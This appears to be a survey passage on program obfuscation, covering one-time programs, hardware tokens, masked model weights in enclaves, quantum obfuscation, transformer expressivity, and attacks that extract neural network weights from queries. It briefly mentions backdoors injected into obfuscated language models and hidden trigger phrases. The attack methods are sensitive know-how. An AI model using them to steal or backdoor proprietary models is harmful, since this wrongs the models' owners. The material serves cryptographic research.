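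The user can also see which memory addresses the processor reads, which can reveal secrets. For example, if a program checks a password letter by letter and stops at the first mistake, the addresses show how many letters were right. Goldreich and Ostrovsky's processor uses a technique called oblivious RAM, which keeps moving and re-encrypting the data so that the addresses reveal nothing. This slows the program by a factor that grows as a power of the logarithm of its running time. Goldreich and Ostrovsky proved that at least a logarithmic slowdown is unavoidable.

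The processor stores just one key but takes part in every step. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum argue in *One-Time Programs* (2008) that this makes the processor fragile, because chips leak information through side channels such as power consumption, and an attacker who learns the key from any one step can decrypt the whole program. *One-Time Programs* also describes such processors as too complex and expensive, almost thirty years after the first proposals.

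In 2017, researchers built a processor of this kind, called HOP, on a reconfigurable chip. Users only have to trust that chip, which holds the key and runs every instruction. Benchmark programs ran 8 to 76 times slower on HOP than on an unprotected system.

### Programs that run only once

Goldwasser and her co-authors proposed a much simpler device, for programs that a user can run on only one input of their choice. The security definition is like VBB's, except that the simulator may query the original program only once. Software alone cannot achieve this, because the user could copy it and run each copy on a different input.

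The device is a one-time memory, which holds two keys, k0 and k1. When the user enters a bit b, the memory returns the matching key and then permanently stops working. The rest of the program is a garbled circuit, a circuit encrypted with a technique Andrew Yao invented in the 1980s. Anyone with one key for each input bit can evaluate the circuit on the input those keys represent and on no other.

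For example, suppose Alice wants to let Bob use a secret gate once, and the gate is AND:

1. Alice picks two random keys for each input wire: A0 and A1 for the first, and B0 and B1 for the second.
2. She encrypts each row of the gate's truth table under the two keys that match its inputs, and shuffles the rows.
3. She puts A0 and A1 in one memory and B0 and B1 in another, and gives Bob both memories and the four ciphertexts.

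| Keys that open the row | Result inside |
|---|---|
| A1 and B0 | 0 |
| A0 and B0 | 0 |
| A1 and B1 | 1 |
| A0 and B1 | 0 |

If Bob wants the result for inputs 1 and 0, he gets A1 and B0, which open only the first row. Every other row needs A0 or B1, and he can no longer get either. Eight of the sixteen possible gates output 0 on these inputs, so Bob cannot tell which of the eight he has used.

In a larger circuit, every internal wire also has two random keys, and a row contains a key for the gate's output wire instead of a result. Bob works through the circuit with one key per wire, without knowing whether each key stands for 0 or 1. Only the rows of the last gates contain results. An input of n bits needs n memories, however large the circuit is.

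Goldwasser and colleagues found that this simple version is hard to prove secure. The simulator has to give Bob a fake circuit with the right output, but it can't get that output until Bob has chosen his whole input. Bob can study the ciphertexts before choosing any bits, and can choose each bit after seeing the keys for earlier bits.

They solved this by having each memory also release a random bit, regardless of which key Bob requests. The exclusive-or of all these bits masks the output. If the two memories in the example release 1 and 0, Alice flips every result in the table, since 1 ⊕ 0 = 1. Bob's row then contains 1, and he computes 1 ⊕ 1 = 0. The simulator can make a fake gate that always gives 1, release 1 from the first memory, and wait for Bob to use the second. It then makes its only query, gets the correct output, 0, and releases 0 from the second memory so that Bob computes 1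 ⊕ 1 ⊕ 0 = 0.

With 128-bit keys, each memory holds 258 bits: two keys, the masking bit and the bit that records its use. A program with a 128-bit input and a one-bit output needs 128 memories, which hold about 4 kilobytes in total. Bob uses each memory once and can use them all at the same time. However, the garbled circuit is at least as large as the program's longest possible computation, whereas a program for the protected processor stays short.

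The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, that memory the device never reads does not leak, and that Bob cannot reset the bit recording that the device has been used. The key that the device does read can leak, because Bob is entitled to it.

The number of memories is hard to reduce. *Lower Bounds in the Hardware Token Model* (Agrawal, Ananth and colleagues, 2013) considers memories that each hold two single bits instead of two keys, and requires security against attackers with unlimited computing power. In this setting, some functions need at least as many memories as there are bits in the user's input, and others need at least as many as there are bits in the owner's input.

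One-time programs can also delegate a task temporarily, a use Goldwasser and Kalai had earlier suggested for obfuscation. If Alice wants Bob to decrypt her email only while she is away in September, she can give him one program for each message she expects. When she returns, the programs he has used no longer work, and any left over won't decrypt messages dated October.

However, one-time memories do not exist in practice, although they would be much simpler than a smart card, according to a blog post also called *One-Time Programs* (2022). The post describes an attempt to use the secure hardware already inside phones and cloud services instead. Another option is a secure enclave, an isolated part of an ordinary processor that even the operating system cannot read. The enclave can run the whole program and reject a second input, or it can only act as the one-time memories for a garbled circuit.

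### Programs that run any number of times

A garbled circuit is safe for only one input. If Bob had both keys for every input wire, he could run it on all inputs and decrypt table rows in combinations that never occur in an honest run. Reusable obfuscation therefore needs a device that takes part in every run. Ideally the device is stateless, meaning it stores a fixed secret and keeps nothing else between calls, so the user gains nothing by cutting its power to reset it.

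*Founding Cryptography on Tamper-Proof Hardware Tokens* (Goyal, Ishai and colleagues, 2010) gave the first general construction of program obfuscation from stateless tokens, under a standard cryptographic assumption. The construction also protects users against a dishonest sender, a threat that ordinary definitions of obfuscation do not cover.

A stateless token can do the same job as Hom, the operation in the 2001 proof that computes on encrypted bits. The token stores a key, receives the encrypted values on a gate's two input wires, and returns an encryption of the gate's output. At the last gate, it returns the result unencrypted. The token must also check that all the values belong to the same run, or a user could treat an input bit as 1 at one gate and as 0 at another. It can do this by tagging each ciphertext with the wire's number and a hash of the whole input. The user calls the token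 about once per gate, so a circuit with a million gates needs about a million calls, but the token stores little more than a key.

The same token can serve many programs. The patent *Universal Secure Token for Obfuscation and Tamper Resistance* describes how to do this with a universal circuit. This circuit takes the secret circuit's description as part of its data, so its own wiring can be public.

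As in the idealised models, the 2001 attack fails because Hom cannot make the necessary calls. The attacker has α only as a ciphertext under D's key, and the token doesn't accept that ciphertext as input.

### Devices that leak

These constructions fail if the token reveals its key. *Program Obfuscation with Leaky Hardware* (Bitansky, Canetti and colleagues, 2011) therefore studies devices that leak. The attacker can choose any function with a short output and learn the result of applying it to the device's memory.

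*Program Obfuscation with Leaky Hardware* points out that general obfuscation with a single device is impossible if the device leaks even one bit. The device's memory and the published software together form a complete program, so the attacker can choose a leakage function that runs the 2001 attack on that program and returns one bit of its secret.

Bitansky and colleagues avoid this by using several devices, each of which can leak any short function of its own memory. No leakage function then has access to the whole program. The attacker may also control all messages between the devices. The number of devices and how much work they do depend on the desired level of security, not on the size of the program.

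An attacker who can choose any function is much stronger than one who measures a chip's power consumption. Some chips with side channels may therefore still be useful despite the result for a single device, but a designer who relies on one chip needs a more specific assumption about what it leaks.

### Masked weights outside an enclave

A company that wants to run its neural network on customers' phones or laptops could keep the whole network in an enclave. If the enclave is secure, customers would have only black-box access, but enclaves on these devices are usually too small and slow for large networks. Several recent designs therefore let the graphics processor (GPU) do most of the computation on disguised weights, while the enclave holds the secrets used to disguise them.

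Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Amulet*, multiply each layer's weight matrix W by secret random matrices and give the GPU Q0^(−1) W Q1. The idealised constructions disguise the steps of a branching program in the same way. For example, write a matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d) as [a b; c d], and let

W = [1 2; 3 4], Q0 = [1 1; 0 1] and Q1 = [1 0; 1 1].

The GPU receives [−4 −2; 7 4]. For the input (1, 2), the enclave sends the GPU (1, 2) × Q0 = (1, 3), and the GPU returns (17, 10). The enclave multiplies this by Q1^(−1) and gets (7, 10), which equals (1, 2) × W. In a network with many layers, the masks of neighbouring layers cancel, so the GPU can run all the layers without help.

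With Amulet, the user calls the enclave twice for each query, first to mask the input and then to unmask the output. The enclave keeps the masks for the first and last layers and adds fresh random masks for each query. It returns only the final answer, such as a label, without the model's confidence scores. In tests on models from ResNet-18 to GPT-2, Amulet was 2.8 to 4.8 times slower than the unprotected model on a GPU.

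Mao and colleagues claim that their masked model reveals no more than a black box that returns only labels. They give proofs for individual layers and argue that the guarantee still holds when the layers run in sequence. They also assume that nobody can see inside the enclave, but side-channel attacks on models in enclaves exist, so Amulet needs separate defences against them.

The claim is too strong even if the enclave is perfect. Many networks use ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0 and does not work on values that a random matrix has mixed. Amulet therefore shuffles the layer's true values and multiplies them by positive random numbers, which leaves their signs unchanged, before the GPU applies ReLU. Suppose the true values are 3, −1 and 2, and the GPU gets four random positive multiples of each. Eight of its twelve numbers are positive, so the user can tell that two of the three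 neurons are active. A label-only black box would not reveal this. By varying the input, the user can also see exactly when a neuron switches on or off, which would help them reconstruct the weights.

Other designs use the enclave more often. In *MirageNet* (Zheng, Li and Ding, 2026), the enclave stores coefficients, the order of shuffled channels and precomputed noise, and it helps reconstruct the output of every convolutional layer. *MirageNet* also assumes a perfectly secure enclave and supports its design mainly with tests against known attacks.

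Designers face the problem that the enclave must be able to remove the masks cheaply. Adding a completely random matrix to W would hide it well, but removing the effect of that matrix would take as much work as computing the layer. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, show that seven published schemes use only four cheap operations on the weights:

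- Shuffling the columns.
- Multiplying each column by a number.
- Changing a small fraction of the entries.
- Adding a low-rank matrix, whose columns are all combinations of a few.

Even when a scheme combines shuffling, rescaling, a few altered entries and a low-rank matrix, an attacker can recover most of each column's direction. Shuffling and rescaling leave the directions unchanged, the altered entries barely affect them, and the low-rank matrix hides only a few of the hundreds of dimensions. Companies often fine-tune a public model, which changes its weights only slightly. The attacker can therefore match the masked columns to the public model's columns, then fine-tune the result on a few answers from the protected model.

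Zhou and colleagues tested this attack on five of the published schemes and on the combination of all four operations, using models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. Copies of the protected models were right about 90% of the time on average, compared with 91% for someone with full access to the weights and 63% for someone who started from the public model without using the masked weights. These schemes therefore gave almost no protection against a user who owned the device and followed the protocol.

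Zhou and colleagues then designed masks that also mix the rows and columns with each other. The copies fell to 62% on average, about the same as without the masked weights. But they did not adapt the attack to the new masks, and do not claim that the masks are secure in general. They did not test Amulet, whose masks also mix rows and columns.

Because the enclave holds part of the program, the 2001 theorem does not rule out a masking scheme that reveals no more than a black box would. But low accuracy in one attack is much weaker evidence that a scheme achieves this than a simulator that works for every attacker.

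### Obfuscated programs as quantum states

A quantum state offers another way to withhold the code without a sealed device. In general, nobody can copy an unknown quantum state, and measuring it usually changes it. An obfuscator could therefore publish a state with public instructions for using it to compute C(x) on any input x. The 2001 attack does not carry over directly, because the attacker has to run the program many times and also evaluate it gate by gate on encrypted data. The first run might destroy the state, and Hom, which does the gate-by-gate evaluation, can compute only on ordinary bits.

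Alagic, Brakerski and colleagues overcame both problems in *Impossibility of Quantum Virtual Black-Box Obfuscation of Classical Circuits* (2020). They proved that no quantum obfuscator, even an inefficient one, achieves VBB for all classical circuits if learning with errors (LWE) is hard for quantum computers.

They deal with the first problem by running the program backwards. A classical circuit has only one correct output for each input, so measuring the output hardly disturbs the state. The attacker can write down the output, reverse the computation and get the original state back.

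They deal with the second by replacing Hom with quantum homomorphic encryption, which LWE makes possible and which allows anyone to compute on encrypted quantum states. The circuit that defeats the obfuscator returns β on input α, as before. On other inputs, it returns an encryption of α, pieces of the public encryption key, and an obfuscated test that checks whether a ciphertext decrypts to β. The attack has three steps:

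1. Run the program to get the encrypted α, the public key and the test, and restore the state after each run.
2. Encrypt the state, and run the program homomorphically on the encrypted α. The result is an encryption of β.
3. Apply the test to the result.

If the program returns zeros in place of β, the test fails, so the attacker can tell the two programs apart. The order of the steps matters because the second may produce a superposition of many ciphertexts for β, and measuring that superposition can destroy the state. By then the attacker no longer needs the state. The test is classical code that only compares a decrypted value with a hidden one, so LWE is also enough to obfuscate it.

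The theorem needs a stronger assumption than the 2001 theorem, although CIRG's review of Anthropic's lattice results found no better attacks on unstructured lattices, which include standard LWE. Alagic and colleagues call their circuits "somewhat contrived", so quantum obfuscation might still work for many useful programs. In 2020, however, nobody knew of a class of circuits that quantum obfuscators could handle and classical ones could not.

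Quantum states may be more useful for preventing copying than for hiding how a program works. Aaronson and colleagues show how to copy-protect any program f that is hard to learn from queries, if everyone can call an ideal classical oracle. The user receives a quantum token that can sign either 0 or 1, but not both. The oracle returns H(x) when given a signature on 0 and f(x) ⊕ H(x) when given a signature on 1, where H is a random function.

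An honest user can get both values by submitting each signature as a superposition and then reversing the computation, which restores the token so they can run the program as often as they like. But if a pirate could make two working copies, someone could extract a signature on 0 from one and a signature on 1 from the other, which the token does not allow. When ordinary code replaces the oracle, copy protection fails for some contrived programs, again because of counterexamples like those from 2001.

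### One-time programs without hardware

Broadbent, Gutoski and Stebila showed in 2013 that quantum states cannot provide one-time programs for deterministic functions without special memories. Although measurement can destroy a quantum state, the user can reverse each run and start again, as in the attack on quantum obfuscation.

Reversal doesn't work if the output is uncertain. *On Best-Possible One-Time Programs* (Gupte, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two bits stored in a single qubit. A user can read either bit with about 85% accuracy, but doing so erases the information needed to read the other. This is an unreliable one-time program for a function with a one-bit input. It doesn't scale, because storing a table of N bits this way takes a number of qubits proportional to N, and the table for a 100-bit input has 2^100 entries.

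Programs whose outputs are meant to be random are more promising. For example, a signing program might choose among a huge number of valid signatures for each message. Once the user measures and keeps one, they can no longer restore the original quantum state. Cryptographers have used this to build quantum one-time programs for signing, and more recently for general randomised functions with sufficiently unpredictable outputs.

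Even these quantum one-time programs can reveal more than one answer. If all the possible outputs on an input have the same parity, the user can measure the parity alone, reverse the computation and repeat this for other inputs. The same would apply to a language model that always answers a given prompt with the same fact in randomly varying words. A quantum one-time version of the model might limit the user to one complete text, but they could still extract the facts for many prompts.

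Gupte and colleagues prove that no general method produces one-time programs that leak as little as possible, even for classical randomised functions, unless quantum computers can efficiently solve every problem in the class SZK. For ordinary obfuscation, iO is such a method.

They can achieve the goal for a narrower class of "testable" programs, which come with a procedure related to checking that the quantum state is still intact. The security definition in effect lets the simulator make another query only after undoing the previous one. Gupte and colleagues prove that programs satisfying this definition leak as little as any testable program can, and they construct such programs for all quantum functionalities using an ideal classical oracle. To avoid the oracle, they propose a form of quantum iO for programs that change their state as they run, but so far this also exists only in the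 oracle model.

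## Can a neural network contain a function that cannot be obfuscated?

An engineer can set a neural network's weights by hand so that it computes a member of the unobfuscatable family. An attacker can then recover the secret from any obfuscated version of that network, so no VBB obfuscator works for all neural networks.

### From threshold circuits to networks

The argument has four steps, and only some of them need an assumption:

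1. TC0 contains an unobfuscatable family. This is the theorem of Barak and colleagues about shallow circuits, and it assumes that factoring Blum integers is hard, or one of the alternatives to that assumption.
2. A threshold gate is a neuron, so a threshold circuit of constant depth and polynomial size is a network with a fixed number of layers and polynomially many neurons. This step needs no assumption.
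3. Most modern networks use ReLU neurons instead. If a gate has integer weights, a weighted total s and a threshold θ, two ReLU neurons can replace it, because ReLU(s − θ + 1) − ReLU(s − θ) is 0 when s is below θ and 1 otherwise. With θ = 3, totals of 2, 3 and 4 give 0, 1 and 2 − 1 = 1. This step assumes that the inputs are bits.
4. An obfuscated network is still code. If a computer can run it with finite precision, an attacker can expand it into logic gates and carry out the 2001 attack.

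Single neurons can compute AND, OR and NOT, so networks whose number of layers can grow with the input size include every circuit. Corollary 3.10 therefore rules out an efficient obfuscator for these networks, and it relies on no unproved assumption. The TC0 theorem is needed only for networks with a fixed number of layers.

The argument requires the class of networks to contain TC0, or at least the unobfuscatable family within it. It is not enough for TC0 to contain the networks, because TC0 contains classes that are trivial to obfuscate, such as linear scoring models with integer weights.

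### Transformers

Language models are transformers, which pass a sequence of tokens through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, an attention step gives every token a weighted average of information from other tokens, and a small feed-forward network then processes each token separately.

The best-known result about transformers and TC0 is an upper limit on what transformers can compute, but an impossibility proof must show that they can compute the functions in the unobfuscatable family. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that TC0 contains everything a transformer can compute in a single pass, if the number of bits in each value grows only with the logarithm of the input length. For a million tokens, that is some multiple of 20 bits.

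Merrill and Sabharwal also show how to set the weights of a transformer with 2d layers so that it can read a description of any threshold circuit of depth d, along with an input, and return the circuit's output. Each pair of layers evaluates one level of the circuit. The first layer fetches the values that each gate needs, and the second averages them and compares the average with the gate's threshold.

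The weights of this transformer are public, so only the description of the circuit can contain a secret. If a company puts an unobfuscatable circuit in a hidden system prompt, the transformer and the prompt together form a program that no obfuscator can protect.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) later showed exactly what transformers can compute when blank tokens are added to the input, in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*. The blanks give the transformer more room for parallel work. With polynomially many of them, transformers with a fixed number of layers compute exactly the yes-or-no functions in uniform TC0, where "uniform" means that a simple algorithm can generate the circuit for each input length. To prove this, Merrill and Sabharwal write each function as a logical formula whose variables stand for positions in the input, and use one blank for every way of assigning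 positions to the variables. For a formula with three variables and an input with 100 positions, this takes a million blanks.

An algorithm that generates circuits from the input length alone cannot build random secrets into them, so the owner again has to supply α, β and the keys in a fixed part of the input. The restriction to yes-or-no functions doesn't matter, because a program can take the position of the desired output bit as an extra input.

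*Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) shows that the result holds for the softmax attention that real models use, and for any width. But if the number of bits per value stays constant, padded transformers compute only AC0, the class of constant-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates, which the TC0 theorem does not cover. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, a survey by Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), reports that transformers without padding can still compute everything in TC0 if their width grows polynomially with the input.

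Transformers become more powerful when they write a chain of thought, a series of intermediate tokens that they read back before answering. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that transformers with polynomially many of these tokens can solve exactly the problems in P, the ones an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. The tokens record the steps of a Turing machine. To find the symbol the machine is reading, the transformer adds up the machine's past movements and looks for the last time the machine was in the same place. A chain of only O(log n) tokens keeps the transformer within TC0.

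With a long chain of thought, the impossibility result therefore assumes only that one-way functions exist. But the program must hide the chain from its users. If it prints the chain, every query reveals intermediate values, such as decrypted bits, which may make the secret easy to find from queries.

| Transformer with a fixed number of layers | What it can compute | Does it include the 2001 counterexample? |
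|---|---|---|
| Constant precision, with padding | AC0 | The TC0 theorem doesn't apply |
| Logarithmic precision, no padding, fixed width | Part or all of TC0 | Yes, if a hidden prompt can describe the circuit |
| Logarithmic precision, with padding | Exactly TC0 | Yes, if factoring Blum integers is hard |
| Logarithmic precision, with a polynomially long hidden chain of thought | Exactly P | Yes, if one-way functions exist |

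These classes describe how transformers behave as their inputs grow, so they don't determine whether a particular model with 16-bit numbers and a limited context can contain a counterexample of some fixed size.

### One neuron and a secret

The third step of the argument assumed that inputs are bits, but many networks also accept other numbers. This can make a secret much easier to find, even in a network with a single neuron. Take α = 1011 again, and let

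N(x) = ReLU(x1 − x2 + x3 + x4 − 2).

On input 1011, the total is 1 − 0 + 1 + 1 − 2 = 1. Each input bit that differs from α lowers the total by 1, so N returns 0 on the other fifteen bit strings. N is therefore the program C with β replaced by the single bit 1. In the talk *Deep Neural Cryptography*, Shamir calls this a corner function because the bit strings are the corners of a cube.

Now suppose users can submit any real numbers. The query (10, 0, 0, 0) gives 10 − 2 = 8, and (0, 10, 0, 0) gives ReLU(−12) = 0. The queries (0, 0, 10, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 10) both give 8. The answer is positive when the 10 is in position 1, 3 or 4, so these four queries reveal α. For an n-bit secret, n queries are enough, compared with about 2^n when users can submit only bits. N is now as easy to learn as a linear scoring model, so an obfuscator can publish it unchanged.

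Clipping the inputs makes the secret hard to find again. Before the neuron, the network applies ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) to each input, which turns negative numbers into 0 and numbers above 1 into 1. The query (10, 0, 0, 0) becomes (1, 0, 0, 0) and gives 0. For inputs between 0 and 1,

N(x) = ReLU(1 − |x1 − α1| − |x2 − α2| − |x3 − α3| − |x4 − α4|),

so the output is nonzero only if the total distance from x to α is less than 1.

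Fractional inputs still help a little, because one query can test two candidates. For example, (0.5, 0, 1, 1) gives 0.5 if α is either 1011 or 0011. No query can test three. Two different corners that are both less than 1 away from the query are less than 2 apart, so they differ in only one bit, and three different corners can't all differ from each other in only one bit. With a 128-bit secret, a million queries therefore succeed with probability at most about 2^−107.

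The same neuron can thus be trivial to obfuscate with one set of allowed inputs and contain a secret that queries almost never find with another. The definition of VBB doesn't determine which set to use, because it lets the simulator query whatever inputs the program accepts. An image classifier might accept 256 brightness levels for each pixel, while a language model that accepts only tokens doesn't let users submit fractions.

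For networks as a class, the answer is still yes, because a network can round its own inputs. If the legal inputs are multiples of some small δ, such as 1/256, the network can compute

(ReLU(x − 1/2 + δ) − ReLU(x − 1/2)) / δ,

which is exactly 0 for every legal input below 1/2 and exactly 1 for all others. The rest of the network then receives only bits. This doesn't work for arbitrary real numbers, because the output of a ReLU network changes continuously and can't jump from 0 to 1.

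### AES as a neural network

In *Deep Neural Cryptography*, Gerault, Hambitzer and colleagues (2026) studied this problem for complete ciphers. They wanted to give networks cryptographic abilities, such as decrypting an input or checking that a user is authorised. Their main example is AES-128, which encrypts 128 bits with a 128-bit key. The attacker can submit any real numbers and see the outputs, but cannot see the weights, which contain the key.

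Corner functions are enough to build AES. Its main component is the S-box, a fixed table that turns 8 bits into 8 other bits. Each output bit is 1 for exactly 128 of the 256 possible inputs, so the network can compute each one by adding 128 corner functions. An XOR takes two neurons, since ReLU(x − k) + ReLU(k − x) equals the XOR of x and k when both are bits. Gerault and colleagues call this a natural implementation. It encrypts correctly if the inputs are bits, but other inputs reveal the key.

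AES begins by XORing each input bit x with a key bit k. The two neurons compute this XOR as |x − k|, so an attacker can test k by submitting x = 0.1 and then x = −0.1. If k = 0, both inputs give 0.1 and the final outputs are the same. If k = 1, they give 0.9 and 1.1, and the final outputs usually differ. The code published with *Deep Neural Cryptography* recovers a 128-bit key from 512 pairs of queries, or four pairs per bit.

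Clipping was enough to protect the single neuron, but it doesn't protect AES. It prevents the attacker from submitting −0.1, but they can still move all eight bits of an input byte slightly towards 1/2:

1. If the S-box output for that byte contains a 1, a corner function falls slightly below 1, and the change usually spreads to the final output.
2. If the S-box output is 00000000, all of its corner functions stay at 0 and nothing changes. This happens only when the S-box input is 01010010.
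3. The attacker tries all 256 values of the byte until the output stays the same. If this happens at 11110000, the key byte is 11110000 ⊕ 01010010 = 10100010.

AES has 16 such bytes, so the attack takes 16 × 256 = 4,096 pairs of queries. Shamir reports that it took negligible time and always succeeded.

These attacks make the natural network easier to obfuscate. Anyone who can query it can find the key and rebuild the network, so publishing the weights reveals nothing more. A network with real-valued inputs can be impossible to VBB-obfuscate only if such queries cannot reveal its secret.

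### Making real-valued queries useless

Gerault and colleagues found a general way to provide this safety. It adds three parts to any network that computes a cryptographic function on bits:

- A steeper clipping function, 3(ReLU(x − 1/3) − ReLU(x − 2/3)), is 0 below 1/3 and 1 above 2/3. The network applies it to every input before encryption and to every output afterwards.
- A mask detects inputs that aren't bits. For each input, it adds a value that is 0 at or below 0, rises to 1 at 1/3, stays there until 2/3, and falls back to 0 at 1.
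- The network subtracts the mask from each output bit and replaces negative results with 0.

If the inputs are bits, the mask is 0 and the cipher works normally. If any input is between 1/3 and 2/3, where clipping doesn't produce a bit, the mask is at least 1 and all the outputs are 0. For other inputs, the cipher receives only bits. For example, if one input is 0.2 and the rest are bits, the cipher receives 0 in place of 0.2. The mask is 0.6, so an output of 1 becomes 0.4 and an output of 0 stays 0. An attacker could have worked this out by submitting 0 instead of 0.2, so they learn nothing new from the fraction.

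This also extends the impossibility of VBB to ReLU networks that accept all real numbers. A designer can build C#D#C′ as a network and add the protection. Someone who can only query the network learns no more than they would by querying it on bit strings, which doesn't reveal γ, but someone with an obfuscated copy can ignore the fractional inputs and recover the source code as before.

The protection adds a constant number of layers and a number of neurons proportional to the number of inputs and outputs. In the published benchmarks, it slowed encryption by 2.8% for a single block and 0.3% for a batch of 10,000. A protected network processed 10,000 blocks in about 11 milliseconds, while a run of the language model GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters, took 539 milliseconds.

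The proof of security assumes exact real arithmetic, which computers don't have. In *Cryptanalysis of Deep Neural Cryptography*, Kim and Lee (2026) recovered the key of protected AES-128 with 128 queries, using an input that the clipping function fails to turn into a bit. Rounding errors can cause this failure. In 16-bit floating point, numbers between 256 and 512 are multiples of 0.25, so for x = 300 the two subtractions round to 299.75 and 299.25, and the clipping function returns 1.5 instead of 1.

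Kim and Lee found inputs that make their attack work in four common number formats, including 64-bit, so higher precision doesn't solve the problem. They block the attack by first forcing every input into the range from 0 to 1. It is still unknown whether the whole construction can be proved secure in floating-point arithmetic. The impossibility result still holds for networks with evenly spaced inputs and exact arithmetic, because they can round every input correctly.

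### How large would the counterexample be?

A network for the full 2001 construction needs a PRF, the operation Hom and a check for β. A rough estimate can use k = 128, with AES as the PRF.

In the 2025 version of the talk, Shamir counts 1,024 neurons for each S-box. AES-128 uses 160 S-boxes, for a total of 163,840 neurons. A simple way of mixing the bytes takes about 5,000 XORs, which adds 10,000 neurons. The XORs with the fixed key need no extra neurons because they can be built into the weights. One evaluation of AES therefore takes about 174,000 neurons, not counting any that only carry values from one layer to the next.

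| Part of the construction | Task | AES evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| E | Encrypt one bit of α | 2 |
| Hom | Decrypt two bits, apply a gate and encrypt the result | 6 |
| B | Decrypt 128 ciphertexts and check for β | 128 |
| C and C′ | Compare the input with α | 0 |

Hom needs two evaluations to decrypt, three to turn its 262-bit query into a new random string, and one to encrypt. B takes a lot of computation because it has to decrypt every bit before checking for β. The check itself takes only one corner neuron with 128 inputs.

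The total is 136 evaluations, or about 24 million neurons. Most neurons have about ten nonzero weights, so the network has about 240 million nonzero weights, less than a third of GPT-2 Large's parameter count. A transformer could use only about 16 million different weights. B uses the same key for all 128 ciphertexts, so the transformer could treat each ciphertext as a token and apply the same weights to all of them.

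The number of gates depends heavily on the choice of PRF. In *Exploring the Cryptographic Limits of Transformer Networks*, Domunco, Draguns and colleagues (2026) compiled small versions of Keccak, the function inside the SHA-3 hash, into threshold circuits. They found that a circuit for r rounds has depth 6r + 2 and that its widest layer has 275w gates, where w is the word length. At full size, with r = 24 and w = 64, their formulas give 146 layers of at most 17,600 gates, or up to 2.6 million gates per evaluation, about fifteen times as many as for AES.

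The attack would also be feasible at this scale. If each multiplication becomes a few hundred logic gates, the AES version has about 10^11 gates. The attacker runs the network once per gate, and each run takes 240 million multiplications, so the total is about 2.4 × 10^19 multiplications. At 10^15 multiplications per second, this takes about seven hours.

### Hand-set weights

A designer chose all the weights in these examples instead of training the networks. Shamir says that several attempts to train a network to compute AES from examples of its inputs and outputs have all failed. The networks can memorise the examples but don't give correct answers on new inputs. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) also cautions that a transformer may not be able to learn a function that it can represent. We should expect training to fail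 on a PRF, because an efficient training method that learned to predict the outputs would break the PRF.

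## Does the impossibility apply to networks that were actually trained?

An engineer can build an unobfuscatable network by hand, but companies want to protect trained networks. In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2024) give two reasons to obfuscate such a network before releasing it. Its weights can reveal part of the training data and how the company built it. Jain and colleagues, who introduced the pseudorandom oracle model, expect obfuscation to work for machine learning models. The impossibility theorems of Barak, Goldwasser, Bitansky and their co-authors don't settle whether they are right, because the theorems don't cover networks trained on ordinary data.

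### Which family, and which secret?

The definition of VBB isn't useful for a single model. If the family contains only one network, the simulator can have that network's weights built in, so publishing the weights counts as a perfect obfuscation.

A meaningful question needs a training procedure that could have produced many different networks. Fix an architecture and a training algorithm, and let the random seed and the private data vary. A parameter n sets the size of the network and the dataset. If h is the network from one training run, an obfuscator O protects it on average if for every efficient attacker A there is an efficient simulator S such that, for every yes-or-no property π of the run,

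| Pr[A(O(h)) = π] − Pr[S^h(1^|h|) = π] |

is negligible in n. The probabilities include the choice of seed and data. An impossibility theorem for trained networks would show that every obfuscator fails this test for some attacker and some property.

The property could concern the weights, a training record or a hidden instruction. The exact weights are a poor choice, because many settings of the weights give the same function. For example, an obfuscator can reorder the neurons in a layer, or double a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias and halve its outgoing weights. No attacker can then recover the original weights. An attack that works on every obfuscator can only use facts that can be learned from every equivalent program.

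A training record is a better candidate. An attacker might want to know whether one patient's file was in the training data, and including that file could affect the network's answers to a few unusual questions. A hidden instruction, such as a secret phrase that changes the model's behavior, resembles the program C from the 2001 proof. But C can be obfuscated on its own, so a secret phrase is not enough to make a network unobfuscatable.

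### Recovering a network from queries

If an efficient algorithm can recover a network exactly from queries, VBB obfuscation of that network is trivial and useless, as it is for the linear scoring model. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) point out in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* that their query-only attack also applies to obfuscated models that a company has made public.

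Their method relies on the fact that a ReLU network is linear except where some neuron switches on or off. Take a network with one neuron,

f(x1, x2) = 2 · ReLU(3x1 + x2 − 6).

At the point (1, 3), the input to the ReLU is 0. Raising x1 by 0.1 gives an output of 0.6, and lowering it by 0.1 gives 0. The same changes to x2 give 0.2 and 0. The slope changes three times as much along x1 as along x2, so the weight on x1 is three times the weight on x2. The attacker looks for such points, uses the slope changes to work out the first layer, and then does the same for the next layer.

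The bends don't reveal a neuron's sign, meaning the side of the bend on which it is active. Since ReLU(s) − ReLU(−s) = s, a neuron and its mirror image bend the output equally and differ only by a linear term, which other neurons could have produced. Carlini and colleagues had to try every combination of signs in a layer, which is infeasible for 256 neurons. Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues (2023), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, replaced this search with a statistical test. They change the input in a direction that affects the target neuron much more than the others. If the neuron is inactive, its ReLU blocks the change, so the side where the output changes more is usually the active one. With this test and separate methods for the first and last hidden layers, they found all 2,048 signs in a network with eight hidden layers in 32 minutes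 on a 256-core computer.

That experiment assumed the attacker already had the rest of the information about the weights. In *Navigating the Deep*, Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025) found that the existing method for recovering that information failed after about three layers. The method sometimes had too few equations, and it treated bends from deeper layers as bends in the layer under attack. After fixing both problems, they carried out the first complete polynomial-time attack on eight-layer networks, though these had only eight neurons per layer.

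Some attackers see only a class label, such as "cat", instead of numerical scores. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024) gives an attack for this case. The paper tests every part of the attack on a network with about a million parameters, but does not run the parts together as a single program.

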